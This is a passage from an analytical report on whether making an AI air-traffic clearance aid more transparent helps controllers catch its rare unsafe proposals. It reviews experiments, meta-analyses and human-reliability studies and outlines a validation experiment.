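| 3 | The outcome it predicts, and how uncertain that is | Closest approach 8 nautical miles, or 6 if the pilot takes 40 seconds to start the turn |

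Each level in Endsley's theory builds on the one before, but Chen and colleagues treat their levels as separate kinds of information, so a controller in a hurry might need only the proposed action and the predicted outcome. A later version of the model, in *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency And Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, adds transparency from the person to the machine. The clearance aid would need this too, since it can work from an outdated clearance if it doesn't receive what the controller said by radio.

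Chen and colleagues expect transparency to improve performance by bringing people's trust into line with the system's reliability. They stress that trust need not rise. Users should trust a system less if a display reveals that it is unreliable. Designers do not always distinguish between matching trust to reliability and raising trust. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes an agent called Mallard, which records each conflict it found and the strategy it chose. Its designers want instructors and controllers to use the record to find poor choices, but they also list "building controller trust through transparency" among its purposes. If Mallard often chose badly, a record that worked as intended would reduce controllers' trust.

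Chen and colleagues also distinguish between replacing bad advice with a good decision and replacing it with another mistake. A controller who sees that a proposed turn is unsafe could change it to one that sends the aircraft into the path of a third. An assessor who counted only the unsafe proposals that controllers accepted unchanged would miss such errors.

Chen, Barnes and colleagues later reported better performance with more transparent agents in their own simulations. But the model contains no numbers that an assessor could use to calculate a miss rate for a new display.

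### How a clearer display can do harm

More information takes longer to read. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it should increase workload, and suggest limiting this by combining information in graphics and letting the software do the calculations. If the clearance aid makes one proposal a minute and its reasons take six seconds to read, reading them uses a tenth of the controller's time. The delay also matters because two aircraft flying towards each other, each at 450 knots, get 2.5 nautical miles closer every ten seconds.

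Controllers may also stop reading the explanations. With the filter in place, about 50 proposals per million are unsafe, or one in 20,000. At one proposal a minute, a controller would see an unsafe one about every 330 working hours, after reading about 20,000 explanations of sound proposals. The last explanation would very likely get less attention than the first.

The wording can influence decisions too. Chen and colleagues point out that a rise from 95 to 99 percent looks small, but the odds improve from 19:1 to 99:1. For military use, they recommend showing the chance of success instead of the chance of failure, because people process information about losses less well. That advice may not suit the clearance aid, because a controller looking for danger might accept a proposal labelled "99 percent safe" more readily than one labelled "1 in 100 unsafe".

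More seriously, a good explanation may make a bad proposal convincing. Suppose the radar shows an aircraft in the wrong place. Using that position, the aid correctly calculates a closest approach of 8 nautical miles and displays it with a sensible reason. All three levels are on the screen, but none of them shows the error.

Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh (2024), in *Human errors and influencing factors in digital control rooms*, distinguish between automation that detects its own failure and signals for help, and automation whose failure the operator has to discover. Displaying uncertainty helps mainly when the system can detect some sign that it may be wrong. The filter already withholds proposals that are unsafe within its environment model, so the aid will detect no problem with many of the unsafe proposals that remain.

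### When better judgement leads to more accidents

Suppose controllers using the old display accept 90 percent of sound proposals and 1 percent of unsafe ones. With a clearer display, they accept 98 percent of sound proposals and 2 percent of unsafe ones. The rate of accepted unsafe clearances doubles, from 0.5 to 1 per million proposals, which leaves no margin below the target. But because almost all proposals are sound, the share of correct decisions rises from 90 to 98 percent, so a trial that measured only this share would favour the more dangerous display.

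Signal detection theory, which Chen and colleagues use to classify decisions about automation, helps to explain this result. It separates people's ability to tell good proposals from bad ones from their general willingness to accept. Write *H* for the share of sound proposals that controllers accept; *m* is still the share of unsafe ones. The usual measure of ability is

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*m*)

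where *z* converts a percentage into a position on a normal curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. For example, *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(90%) is 1.28 and *z*(1%) is −2.33. The old display gives a *d*′ of 3.6 and the clearer one 4.1. The controllers have therefore become better at telling unsafe proposals from sound ones, but they accept more of both.

The average of *z*(*H*) and *z*(*m*) measures their willingness to accept. If it had stayed the same while their ability improved, they would have missed only half as many unsafe proposals as before:

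| | Sound proposals accepted | Unsafe proposals accepted | *d*′ | Accepted unsafe clearances per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old display | 90% | 1% | 3.6 | 0.5 |
| Clearer display, same willingness to accept | 94% | 0.5% | 4.1 | 0.25 |
| Clearer display, greater willingness to accept | 98% | 2% | 4.1 | 1 |

The same gain in controllers' ability can halve or double the number of unsafe clearances they accept. The design documents don't show how much controllers' ability will improve or how their willingness will change. An assessor therefore cannot tell from these documents whether the clearer display makes the aid safer or more dangerous.

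### When an explanation gives the real reasons

The argument for transparency also assumes that the displayed reasons are the ones that produced the proposal. This is often doubtful with a neural network, because many methods generate an explanation afterwards from a simplified approximation of the network. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, warn that such explanations may create "an illusion of understanding". There is usually no known correct explanation to compare them with. A complete description of the network would be faithful, but no controller could use it.

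Schuster and Boge propose checking explanations for consistency instead. Their criterion for a single method is that it must explain similar cases similarly and different cases differently. Let *a* and *b* be two cases, each consisting of an input and the network's output, and let *X*(*a*) and *X*(*b*) be their explanations. With *d* for the distance between two cases or two explanations, the criterion is:

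if *d*(*a*, *b*) < *ε*, then *d*(*X*(*a*), *X*(*b*)) < *δ*

if *d*(*a*, *b*) > *ε*′, then *d*(*X*(*a*), *X*(*b*)) > *δ*′

The assessor has to choose the four limits to suit the application. Schuster and Boge allow occasional exceptions to the second condition, because two different cases can sometimes have the same explanation.

If every aircraft moves by a few metres and the clearance aid's proposal stays the same, its explanation should stay almost the same. If the proposal switches from a left turn to a right turn, the explanation should normally change too. Engineers can test both behaviours on the aid without any controllers.

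Methods that pass this test must then give the same explanation when they are used to explain the same thing about the same case, and different explanations for clearly different cases. Schuster and Boge want each method checked individually first, since several unreliable methods might agree by chance.

Popular methods have failed such checks. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a network's answer. One study found that most kinds of map looked very similar for trained networks and for untrained ones with random settings. Such maps are poor evidence of what a trained network has learned. In other studies, SHAP and LIME were used to estimate how much each input contributed to an answer, and their results rarely agreed.

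Passing the criteria is weaker evidence than failing them, because explanations can be consistent and still wrong. Schuster and Boge describe their work as purely conceptual and say that earlier studies show only that failing the criteria undermines an explanation. Researchers still need to measure how strongly passing correlates with correctness, using benchmarks where the correct explanation is known. Even a strong correlation would support only the first step from transparency to safety, because a controller can misread or ignore a correct explanation.

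Designers can avoid part of the problem by displaying a record of what the software did. Mallard shows the strategy that its algorithm selected, so nobody has to reconstruct it. The clearance aid could likewise display the filter's calculation. That would faithfully explain why the filter let a proposal through, but not why the network chose it.

### How well analysts have predicted what crews do

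Nuclear engineers have long tried to predict human performance before an accident happens. In human reliability analysis (HRA), they estimate the probability that people will fail at a particular task. Many methods start from a basic error rate and adjust it for factors such as time pressure, training and display quality. In an invented example, a basic rate of 0.1 percent is doubled for time pressure and multiplied by five for a poor display, which gives 1 percent.

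The best test of these predictions is a study supported by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), with organisations from ten countries. According to NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014), 14 crews of licensed operators worked through emergencies in a full-scale control room simulator in Halden, Norway. Thirteen teams of analysts produced 14 sets of predictions about 15 possible failures. The staff who analysed the crews' performance did not know the predictions, and the group that evaluated the predictions did not see the crews' results until afterwards.

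One emergency was a burst tube in a steam generator, which the crew had to identify and isolate. All the crews succeeded in the simple version, but in the complex version, the radiation readings that help to reveal the leak had failed, and 7 of the 14 crews did not complete the task as required. One team of analysts had predicted a 2 percent chance of failure, assuming that crews would not need to diagnose anything further once they were following the emergency procedures. If that prediction had been right and the crews were independent, the chance of seven or more failures would have been about four in a billion. Another team predicted a 2.5 percent chance of failure on a different task, and every crew failed it.

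The other emergency was a loss of the water supply to the steam generators. In the complex version, two of the three water-level readings were wrong, and seven of the ten crews in the analysis did not start emergency cooling before the steam generators ran dry. The screens still showed how the levels were changing, but crews absorbed in the procedure for restoring the water did not stop to work out what was happening. Designers therefore can't safely assume that operators will use information just because it is on the display.

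All seven crews then started the cooling in time to prevent core damage. Most analysts had been too pessimistic, because they assumed that one failure makes the next more likely. One team put the chance of a second failure at 31 percent. Seven crews are too few to refute that figure convincingly, since all seven would succeed about 7 percent of the time even if it were right.

The analysts' predictions for the same task also differed from each other, by up to a factor of 100 in the burst-tube scenarios and about a factor of 10 in the others, even with the highest and lowest estimates removed. No method's predictions were consistently too high or too low, so an assessor cannot ensure a cautious estimate by choosing a method considered conservative.

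NRC concludes that HRA can predict how crews perform but needs important improvements. Taken together, the predictions ranked the four hardest burst-tube tasks in the right order. Analysts who described in detail how a crew might go wrong often anticipated what happened, although this did not reliably make their probabilities more accurate. Like the teams who analysed the ammonia plant, the analysts were better at judging which events were more likely than at estimating how likely each was.

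The study could not separate the quality of a method from the skill of the people using it, because it did not give the same method to several teams. It also could not test predictions of very rare errors. If none of 14 crews fails, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01 percent to 13 percent.

If analysts' estimates of *m* for the clearance aid also differed by a factor of 100, from 0.1 to 10 percent, the predicted number of accepted unsafe clearances would range from 0.05 to 5 per million, or from 20 times better than the target to five times worse. The real spread might be even larger, because analysts know much less about such aids than about emergency procedures in nuclear plants. Cheng and colleagues found that researchers studying human error in digital control rooms give little consideration to how much operators trust the automation or whether they can tell what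 it is doing. An analyst estimating the effect of a clearer display would therefore have little data to use.

### The dispute over the degree of automation

The "lumberjack effect", named after the idea that taller trees fall harder, is a proposed general rule for predicting human performance from the design of automation. According to the rule, a higher degree of automation improves routine performance and reduces workload, but leaves people less able to cope when the automation fails. The degree of automation is how much of the work of gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out is done by the machine.

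Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), defend this rule with their earlier meta-analysis of 18 experiments. It used rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and are positive when two things tend to rise together. The average correlation between the degree of automation and performance was 0.51 in routine work and −0.34 after the automation failed. Situation awareness also tended to fall as automation increased. Wickens and colleagues' explanation is that people who leave more to the machine lose track of what is happening and are then unprepared to take over.

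The harm appeared greatest when automation moved from analysing a situation to choosing actions. The correlation with performance after a breakdown was then −0.90, though that figure came from only two experiments. The clearance aid also goes beyond analysis, because it proposes a clearance instead of just pointing out a conflict.

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), doubt that the rule applies to professionals doing complex work. They note that only four of the 18 experiments used non-student participants. One of these four tested air traffic controllers and found no significant effect on any of the six measures in the meta-analysis. Jamieson and Skraaning argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple laboratory tasks, so researchers cannot use a general model of how people process information to deduce how experts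 will perform.

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) describes a later test of the rule with expert operators in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator. A computer system helped crews carry out test procedures at three degrees of automation, with a manual version for comparison. More automation did not significantly worsen the crews' handling of a failure, and it improved their situation awareness on the measure used.

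Wickens and colleagues object that the study tested a failure in the plant, not in the automation. A valve did not close, but the system advising the crews kept working, so they never had to cope with bad or missing advice. They add that the study measured situation awareness by asking which readings were important, not what the readings currently were. The study did not measure routine performance and may have had too few crews to detect a difference. The operators' own ratings also suggested that more automation left them more out of touch with the work. In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answer these criticisms and maintain their sceptical conclusion.

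The objection about the valve is strong for the clearance aid, whose most dangerous failure is bad advice. But Jamieson and Skraaning are right that experiments on students are weak evidence about experienced controllers. The one experiment with controllers found no significant effect, which could mean that there is no effect or that the experiment was too small to detect it.

Even if the lumberjack effect applies to controllers, it predicts only the direction of the change in the miss rate, not its size. A rank correlation of −0.34 is compatible with a rise from 1 to 1.1 percent, which the aid's safety margin could absorb, or from 1 to 10 percent, which would put the aid at five times its target.

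## What experiments on transparency have found

Researchers test transparency by giving people the same automation with more or less of its reasoning on the screen, then measuring trust, understanding, workload or performance. Improving one of these does not necessarily improve another. A controller might like the clearance aid more and understand it better, but still accept as many unsafe proposals as before. The most important result for the safety case is therefore how much wrong advice people accept.

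### Three experiments in a nuclear control room

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator. Two concerned automation that acts on single components, such as interlocks, which block an action when it would be unsafe. The transparent version displayed the automation's activity beside each component on the operators' screens. It also provided detailed displays and, in one experiment, spoken messages.

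*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reports that crews with the transparent version responded faster to upsets in the plant and noticed more deviations. They also achieved more of their goals, such as completing every step of a start-up, and found the work less complex. They rated their own situation awareness higher only when the spoken messages explained why equipment had failed as well as what had failed.

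In the other experiment, an automated agent ran whole procedures to start the plant from cold, and the crew watched and stepped in when the agent was interrupted. Extra displays showed the step in progress, the actions still to come, past activity and any alerts. Crews with these displays did no better at reaching their goals, and their workload and situation awareness were about the same. They noticed fewer deviations in the plant and checked its readings less often.

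Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators could not keep up with the plant and the agent at once, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant. But the experiments differed in both the type of automation and how it was displayed, so the results cannot show which difference mattered. Putting the clearance aid's reasons beside the aircraft on the radar screen could therefore avoid the problem if separate displays caused it, but not if the cause was that an agent chose the actions.

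The good results for single components still deserve weight because they come from professionals in a realistic simulator. Hidden automation can also be deadly. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) discusses the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, in which a part was played by MCAS, an automatic function that its developers had designed to work without pilots noticing it.

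However, none of the three experiments measured anything like the miss rate *m*. The crews had to deal with upsets and interruptions, whereas a controller using the clearance aid has to decide whether each proposal is safe.

### Results for different kinds of work

Van de Merwe and colleagues looked for experiments on transparency in safety-critical work published between 2000 and January 2021 and found 17 that met their criteria. About half were military. The review groups them by what people had to do with the automation:

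| Task | Studies | Performance | Workload | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to proposals | 6 | More correct decisions in three, no effect in one | No change | Measured in one, with mixed results |
| Supervise and intervene | 5 | Mostly better, but worse in the nuclear experiment with the agent | Lower in several, higher in one | Better or unchanged |
| Only monitor | 6 | Measured in one, with no effect | Mixed | Better in some, unchanged in others |

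Results look encouraging for people who respond to a system's proposals, as a controller using the clearance aid does. In one experiment, participants acted as air traffic controllers and accepted or rejected advice on resolving conflicts. More transparency led to fewer losses of separation.

The participants in that experiment do not appear to have been controllers, though. Only four of the 17 studies used people experienced in the work: nuclear operators in one, airline pilots in another and car drivers in two. Twelve used other participants, typically students or local residents. Samples ranged from 10 to 176 people.

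The pilots worked as ground operators, finding alternative airports for aircraft that could not land at their destination. A planning program recommended diversions, and the pilots had to check that these were valid. When the program was more transparent, the pilots checked its recommendations less. Checking less saves time when the recommendation is good, but it might also lead a controller to miss an unsafe clearance.

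According to the review, people in three studies became better at both accepting correct proposals and rejecting wrong ones. However, its more detailed account describes better rejection in only one of these studies. For the other two, it reports only higher overall accuracy, which can rise just because people accept more correct proposals.

### Accepting more good advice without catching more bad advice

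Researchers at the University of Western Australia have studied this difference in experiments on decision aids. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on a mission. They had to compare the vehicles' travel time, fuel use and risk of discovery, give each factor its stated weight, and allow for route conditions such as rain. A program called the Recommender made the same comparison and proposed a vehicle. The students had 25 seconds to accept the proposal or choose the other vehicle.

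Each student completed 100 missions with low transparency and 100 with high transparency. The Recommender was wrong in 25 percent of the missions. In the low condition, the display showed the weight the Recommender gave each factor. In the high condition, graphs also showed which conditions the Recommender had taken into account, how much it had added or subtracted for each, and the resulting scores.

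This made the Recommender's mistakes visible. The rain symbol was missing from the graph if the Recommender had overlooked rain on the route, and the number was wrong if it had miscalculated the rain's effect. The experiment therefore avoided explanations that do not match what the system did.

| Measure | Effect of high transparency |
|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | More |
| Wrong advice rejected | No change |
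| Ability to tell correct advice from wrong (*d*′) | Higher |
| Tendency to accept advice | Stronger |
| Time taken for correct decisions | Shorter |
| Workload, as rated by the students | Lower |
| Trust and ease of use, as rated by the students | Higher |

The students accepted more of the correct advice, and the increase was fairly large, at 0.57 to 0.70 standard deviations. But they caught no more of the wrong advice, even though the evidence against it was on the screen. Each student saw about 25 wrong recommendations at each level of transparency, so a large improvement would probably have been detected.

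*d*′ rose even though people missed as many errors as before. This happens whenever *H*, the share of correct advice that people accept, goes up and *m* stays the same. Suppose people accept 80 percent of correct advice and 30 percent of wrong advice, and a clearer display raises the 80 to 85. Then *d*′ goes from 1.37 to 1.56. If a quarter of the advice is wrong, the share of correct decisions also rises, from 77.5 to 81.3 percent, entirely because people accept more of the correct advice.

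That gain would be useful in a control room, but it would not reduce the number of unsafe clearances that reach pilots.

In other experiments with similar tasks, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) and Tatasciore and Loft (2024) also found that the benefit of transparency came more from accepting correct advice than from rejecting wrong advice. In another such experiment, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) found that people with more transparency rejected less of the wrong advice and were worse at telling it from correct advice.

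Gegoff and colleagues (2023) told participants before each block of missions how reliable the aid would be. Higher transparency helped people reject wrong advice when they knew that the aid was less reliable. When the aid was more reliable, they still accepted too much wrong advice, perhaps because they no longer examined the display closely. Transparency may therefore not help people catch the clearance aid's errors, since that aid would be right almost all the time.

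### Confidence labels, warnings and a choice of display

If people do not look closely enough at the reasons, a designer might try to tell them when to look. In the 2024 experiment, about half the students also saw whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which they knew meant 90 and 60 percent. When it was only somewhat confident, these students took longer and rejected more of its advice, both wrong and correct. When it was highly confident, they were faster and rejected less of both. Overall, the labels made no difference to accuracy, with or without high transparency.

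Confidence labels have worked better elsewhere. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave pilots an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft and found that those who saw its current confidence were less likely to follow wrong advice. But when its confidence was low, the aid was right only 25 percent of the time, so pilots could do well by disagreeing with it, and some reported doing this.

The clearance aid would probably label its worst errors "highly confident", because it would detect no problem with many of the unsafe proposals that get past its filter. If controllers behaved like the students, that label would make them less likely to reject these proposals.

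*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) describes another experiment with uncrewed vehicles, in which some participants received feedback on their trust. If they trusted the aid too much or too little, the feedback told them to take their time and check the display carefully. Higher transparency improved the accuracy of their decisions, their speed and their ratings of workload, trust and usability. The feedback did not improve accuracy or add to the benefit of transparency. This result matters for training because instructions to check carefully are easy to give and appear in many courses.

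In Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues' *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, people could choose how much information to see. They used the automation no more accurately than with a fixed display.

*Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) separates the effect of the extra information from that of the recommendation. The information improved performance only when a recommendation came with it. This may be because it helped people judge the recommendation, or because it made them more willing to follow a recommendation that was usually right.

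Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, tested an imperfect aid in a simplified ship-navigation task. When told beforehand which features of the traffic the aid used, people followed its advice more and avoided collisions better. Showing the aid's confidence alongside each recommendation brought no benefit. Following an aid more often improves results if the aid is usually right, but doesn't by itself prevent the remaining errors.

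### Understanding the system

The evidence that transparency improves understanding is stronger, and some of it comes from experienced professionals. *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, published by van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues in 2024, reports an experiment in which 34 ship navigators were asked to interpret the displays of an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. The navigators saw 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex. Four versions of the display showed different amounts of information about the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

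More transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without adding to their mental workload. Complex traffic generally made the system harder to follow, but with more transparency it no longer reduced how well the navigators understood the system's reasoning. However, they took longer to grasp what the system had decided and planned when the display included its reasoning. Van de Merwe and colleagues therefore advise care in applications where time is short.

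The Australian students, by contrast, decided faster with more transparency. This may be because the Recommender's graphs did arithmetic that the students would otherwise have had to do in their heads, while the navigators had more to take in. The clearance aid's display could also save time if it calculated the closest approach between two aircraft, but a paragraph of reasons would probably slow decisions down.

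Giving people more information does not always improve their understanding. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017) reviewed five early experiments, only one of which measured situation awareness. In that experiment, situation awareness improved when the display showed the agent's reasoning and predicted outcomes, but not when the display also showed how uncertain these were.

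The closest work to the clearance aid is the Project Bluebird study of November 2026, in which controllers thought aloud while they watched two agents handle simulated traffic. Procter and colleagues report that the controllers generally found the rule-based agent, Hawk, easy to follow, but were baffled when it kept giving headings to an aircraft that could have gone back to its own navigation. The other agent, Falcon, plans for many aircraft together and displays those plans. The controllers liked seeing complete plans but said there was "a lot to interpret".

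The sessions were meant to improve the displays, and they did not measure performance or include a comparison group without the extra information. They show that controllers can use such displays to diagnose what an agent is doing, but not that controllers would catch more unsafe clearances with them.

### Workload

In their review, Van de Merwe and colleagues found little sign that more information overloads people, which is a common worry among designers. Only two studies reported higher workload. In one, people looked at the display for longer at a time. In the other, people guiding a robot along a track reported more *physical* effort, apparently because they had more text to read. The remaining studies that measured workload found no change or a reduction.

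But the navigators reported no extra workload even when they needed more time to understand the system, so an assessor who relied on workload ratings alone would miss that delay.

A recent experiment with military pilots seems to contradict the reassuring findings. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) tested 24 US Army aviators who averaged about 2,600 flight hours. On a desktop simulator, they did four tasks at once: watching warning lights, answering radio calls, keeping a moving circle on target and balancing fuel between tanks. When an aviator's estimated workload became too high, the automation either took over a task or suggested that the aviator hand one over.

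In the transparent condition, a panel showed the aviators the estimated workload and the thresholds at which the automation would act, and gave them some influence over the automation's decisions. In the opaque condition, they saw only the switches for each task. Each aviator did a ten-minute run in every combination of display and handover method.

Vogl and colleagues conclude that transparency increased workload and made multitasking and monitoring worse. They recommend opaque displays by default, with transparency used selectively. However, the averages in their own table mostly point the other way. The figures below combine the two handover methods, and the scores for multitasking and monitoring are turned round so that higher is better:

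| Measure | Opaque | Transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Workload, as rated by the aviators (0 to 100) | 61.4 | 61.0 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Monitoring of warning lights | 65.2 | 67.5 |
| Comprehension of the situation (0 to 1) | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Prediction of what would happen next (0 to 1) | 0.29 | 0.63 |

On these numbers, the aviators multitasked better with the transparent display and were much better at predicting what would come next. Only comprehension was worse. The difference in rated workload was far too small to be statistically significant. Either the table contains errors or the conclusion gets the direction of several results wrong, so the recommendation of opaque displays has weak support until someone resolves the conflict.

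The panel in the experiment explained when the automation would take over a task, but gave no reasons for judging whether a particular piece of advice was right. The clearance aid needs to give those reasons.

### Trust

Transparency often raises trust, but not always. Bhaskara's review describes one experiment in which trust rose only when the display included uncertainty, and another in which showing the agent's reasoning raised trust but showing uncertainty did not. In the experiment with army aviators, transparency had no significant effect on trust, but the aviators were more comfortable relying on the automation when they could decide whether to hand over a task.

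A rise in trust is hard to interpret without data on performance. The Recommender was right 75 percent of the time in both conditions, yet the students trusted it more when it was transparent. This was an improvement if they had trusted it too little before, and they did accept more of its correct advice. But they were no better at finding its mistakes.

Transparency should lower trust when an agent performs badly, and the Bluebird controllers' trust did go down as well as up. They saw an agent repeatedly fail to make an early plan for a pair of aircraft, and one controller described building up an "increasing amount of negativity" towards it.

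Procter and Rouncefield conclude from their study of British operations rooms that making agents' behaviour transparent to controllers will be essential. That is a reasonable inference from how controllers check their current tools, but the study did not compare more transparent tools with less transparent ones.

Another project tested professional controllers in a simulated remote tower, where they supervise an airfield through cameras and microphones. *Final Validation Experiment of the TRUSTY Project* (2025), from the French civil aviation university ENAC, describes how 17 controllers managed traffic at Toulouse-Blagnac while supervising a smaller aerodrome, where an AI system detected events from video and sound. ENAC wanted to learn how transparency and explanations foster trust, and states that the experiment was not about measuring controllers' performance. Even a clear result on trust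 would therefore not establish the miss rate.

### Why the meta-analyses disagree

Two meta-analyses, which statistically combine the results of many experiments, have reached different conclusions about whether transparency helps on average. Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023), in *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency*, are favourable. The Australian researchers cite their work among reviews that link transparency to more accurate use of automation without adding time or workload. Rajabiyazdi, in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, combined ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average.

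These findings conflict less than they seem to. Failing to establish an average benefit does not show that there is none, especially with ten studies whose results vary. Suppose, with invented figures, that five experiments find a gain of 0.6 standard deviations and five find a loss of 0.2. The average is a gain of 0.2, but treating the ten results as a simple sample gives a 95 percent confidence interval from a loss of 0.1 to a gain of 0.5. It would then be correct to say both that transparency can help and that an average benefit is unproven.

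The choice of outcome probably matters too. "More accurate use of automation" describes how well people decide when to follow advice, while "task performance" can also include how quickly a crew responds to an upset or how many targets a soldier finds. In the Australian experiments, transparency helped people accept good advice but not reject bad advice, so a meta-analysis would find a benefit for overall accuracy but no effect on missed errors.

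Researchers also mean different things by transparency. Some engineers call a system transparent when the user does not notice it at all, which is the opposite of the meaning used here. Even among experiments based on the same three-level model, Skraaning and colleagues found that designers had put the same kind of information at different levels, sometimes within a single display. "High transparency" in one experiment may therefore resemble "medium transparency" in another, which makes an average of their results hard to interpret.

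The effect of transparency seems to depend on how much information people are shown. In most of the early experiments that Bhaskara reviewed, showing an agent's reasoning improved performance, but in some of them further information made it worse. Skraaning and colleagues report that performance sometimes improved as the three-level model predicts, but did not always follow the predicted trend from one level to the next. They consider it premature to treat the model as validated. Averaging results across all levels can hide the fact that some amounts of information help and others harm.

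The disagreement also follows an existing dispute about automation. Wickens defends the lumberjack effect as a general rule, whereas Rajabiyazdi worked in a research group led by Skraaning and Jamieson, who doubt that such rules predict what experts do. This does not discredit either analysis, but it is a reason to look at the individual experiments before accepting an average.

### How often the automation was wrong

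People's behaviour depends on how often they expect an error, so a result from one error rate may not hold at another. The experiments differ greatly in this respect, and many of them did not ask people to judge advice at all:

| Study | People | How often the automation was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* | 131 students | 25 percent of recommendations |
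| Vogl and colleagues | 24 army aviators | No rate of wrong advice; the automation's target score was 80 percent on three tasks and 85 percent on tracking |
| Skraaning and Jamieson | Licensed nuclear crews | No proposals to judge; crews responded to upsets and interruptions |
| van de Merwe and colleagues | 34 ship navigators | No accept-or-reject task; navigators interpreted the system's decisions and plans |
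| Procter and colleagues | Air traffic controllers | No count; controllers often judged the agents' work to be below standard |
| ENAC | 17 air traffic controllers | No figure given; the subject was trust |

With its filter in place, the invented clearance aid makes one unsafe proposal in 20,000. The Recommender was wrong 5,000 times as often. A student saw about 25 wrong recommendations in 100 missions, which took less than an hour. At one proposal a minute, a controller would need more than 8,000 working hours, or about five years, to see that many unsafe proposals from the aid.

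The 25 percent error rate was a reasonable choice because people tend to rely on an aid that is right more than about 70 percent of the time, and frequent errors provide enough data for statistical analysis. At the clearance aid's error rate, the 131 students together would probably have seen at most one wrong recommendation in the 13,100 missions with high transparency.

The students also learned after every mission whether the Recommender had been right. A controller gets much less feedback. If two aircraft stay apart after an unsafe clearance only because the wind changed or a pilot turned early, nobody may notice that the clearance was unsafe.

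Both differences suggest that the experiments overstate how well transparency would help controllers catch rare errors. Gegoff and colleagues' results also suggest this, since transparency helped people reject wrong advice only when they knew the aid was less reliable. Controllers do know far more about traffic than students know about uncrewed vehicles, and may quickly see that a proposed turn is wrong. But the airline pilots were also experienced professionals, and they checked the program's plans less when they could see more of its reasoning.

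## The experiments still needed

No experiment has measured how many unsafe proposals professional controllers accept from an aid that is almost always right, so the makers of the clearance aid would have to run one. It should test whether a more transparent display lowers the share of unsafe proposals that controllers miss without making them reject many more sound ones.

### Setting up the comparison

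Controllers handle the same simulated traffic with no aid, with an aid that shows only the clearance it proposes, and with an aid that also shows its reasons and the closest approach it predicts. Both versions of the aid must show the same proposals at the same moments, because otherwise a difference in misses could come from the advice rather than the display.

Controllers without the aid receive no proposals, so the experimenters also need a measure that works in all three conditions. They can count the unsafe clearances that reach pilots, whether they came from the aid or the controller. This count includes cases where a controller changes a bad proposal into another bad clearance. With it, the experimenters could also find that controllers do better with the transparent display than with the plain one, but best with no aid.

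Keeping the situations identical takes some care, because every decision changes the traffic that follows. The aircraft involved in an unsafe proposal can enter the sector shortly before it is made, so that earlier decisions hardly affect them. Watkins, Grasso and colleagues' *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6* describes a similar precaution in nuclear experiments for the NRC, where each participant worked in a crew with two researchers who followed a script. In the controllers' simulator, researchers could play the pilots and the controllers of neighbouring sectors.

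The participants should be licensed en-route controllers who had no part in developing the aid. They should receive the training the operator plans to give before the aid enters service, including what controllers will be told about the aid's reliability. The traffic should be heavy enough for reading time to matter. *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer* describes a suitable simulation, with more than 15 aircraft on average, up to three conflicts at once, and a training sector that needs no special familiarisation. Comparing the results with those from a quieter version of the same traffic would show whether any benefit disappears when controllers are busy.

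At one proposal a minute, a two-hour session contains 120 proposals, and the experimenters can make ten of them unsafe. These ten should be kinds that the aid's filter misses, such as a proposal based on an outdated clearance or a wrong radar position. Instructors like those who graded the Bluebird agents for Carvell and colleagues could confirm beforehand which proposals are unsafe. Some of the unsafe proposals will contain no clue that a controller could notice. The experimenters should report these separately, since displaying the aid's reasons could not help a controller catch them.

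The session also needs sound proposals that look dangerous. Otherwise, a controller could do well by rejecting anything that looks dangerous. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) gave students a simulated air traffic task with 30 real conflicts and 18 near misses, in which aircraft came close but kept the required separation.

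### Decisions and the time they take

*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* distinguishes misuse of an aid (accepting incorrect advice) from disuse (rejecting correct advice). The experiment has to measure both, because a controller can reduce misuse by rejecting more advice, correct or not.

Rejections of sound proposals are harder to interpret. A controller may reject a safe clearance because they prefer another one, which does little harm. Asking why after each rejection would interrupt the work, so the experimenters could replay the session afterwards and ask then.

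A replay can also help explain the misses. *Keeping an Eye on AI (2026)* treats monitoring an AI system as a signal detection task, in which people must have access to the relevant cues, notice them and interpret them correctly. Eye tracking can show whether a controller looked at the aid's reasons. If the controller looked and still accepted the proposal, a clearer layout is unlikely to be enough.

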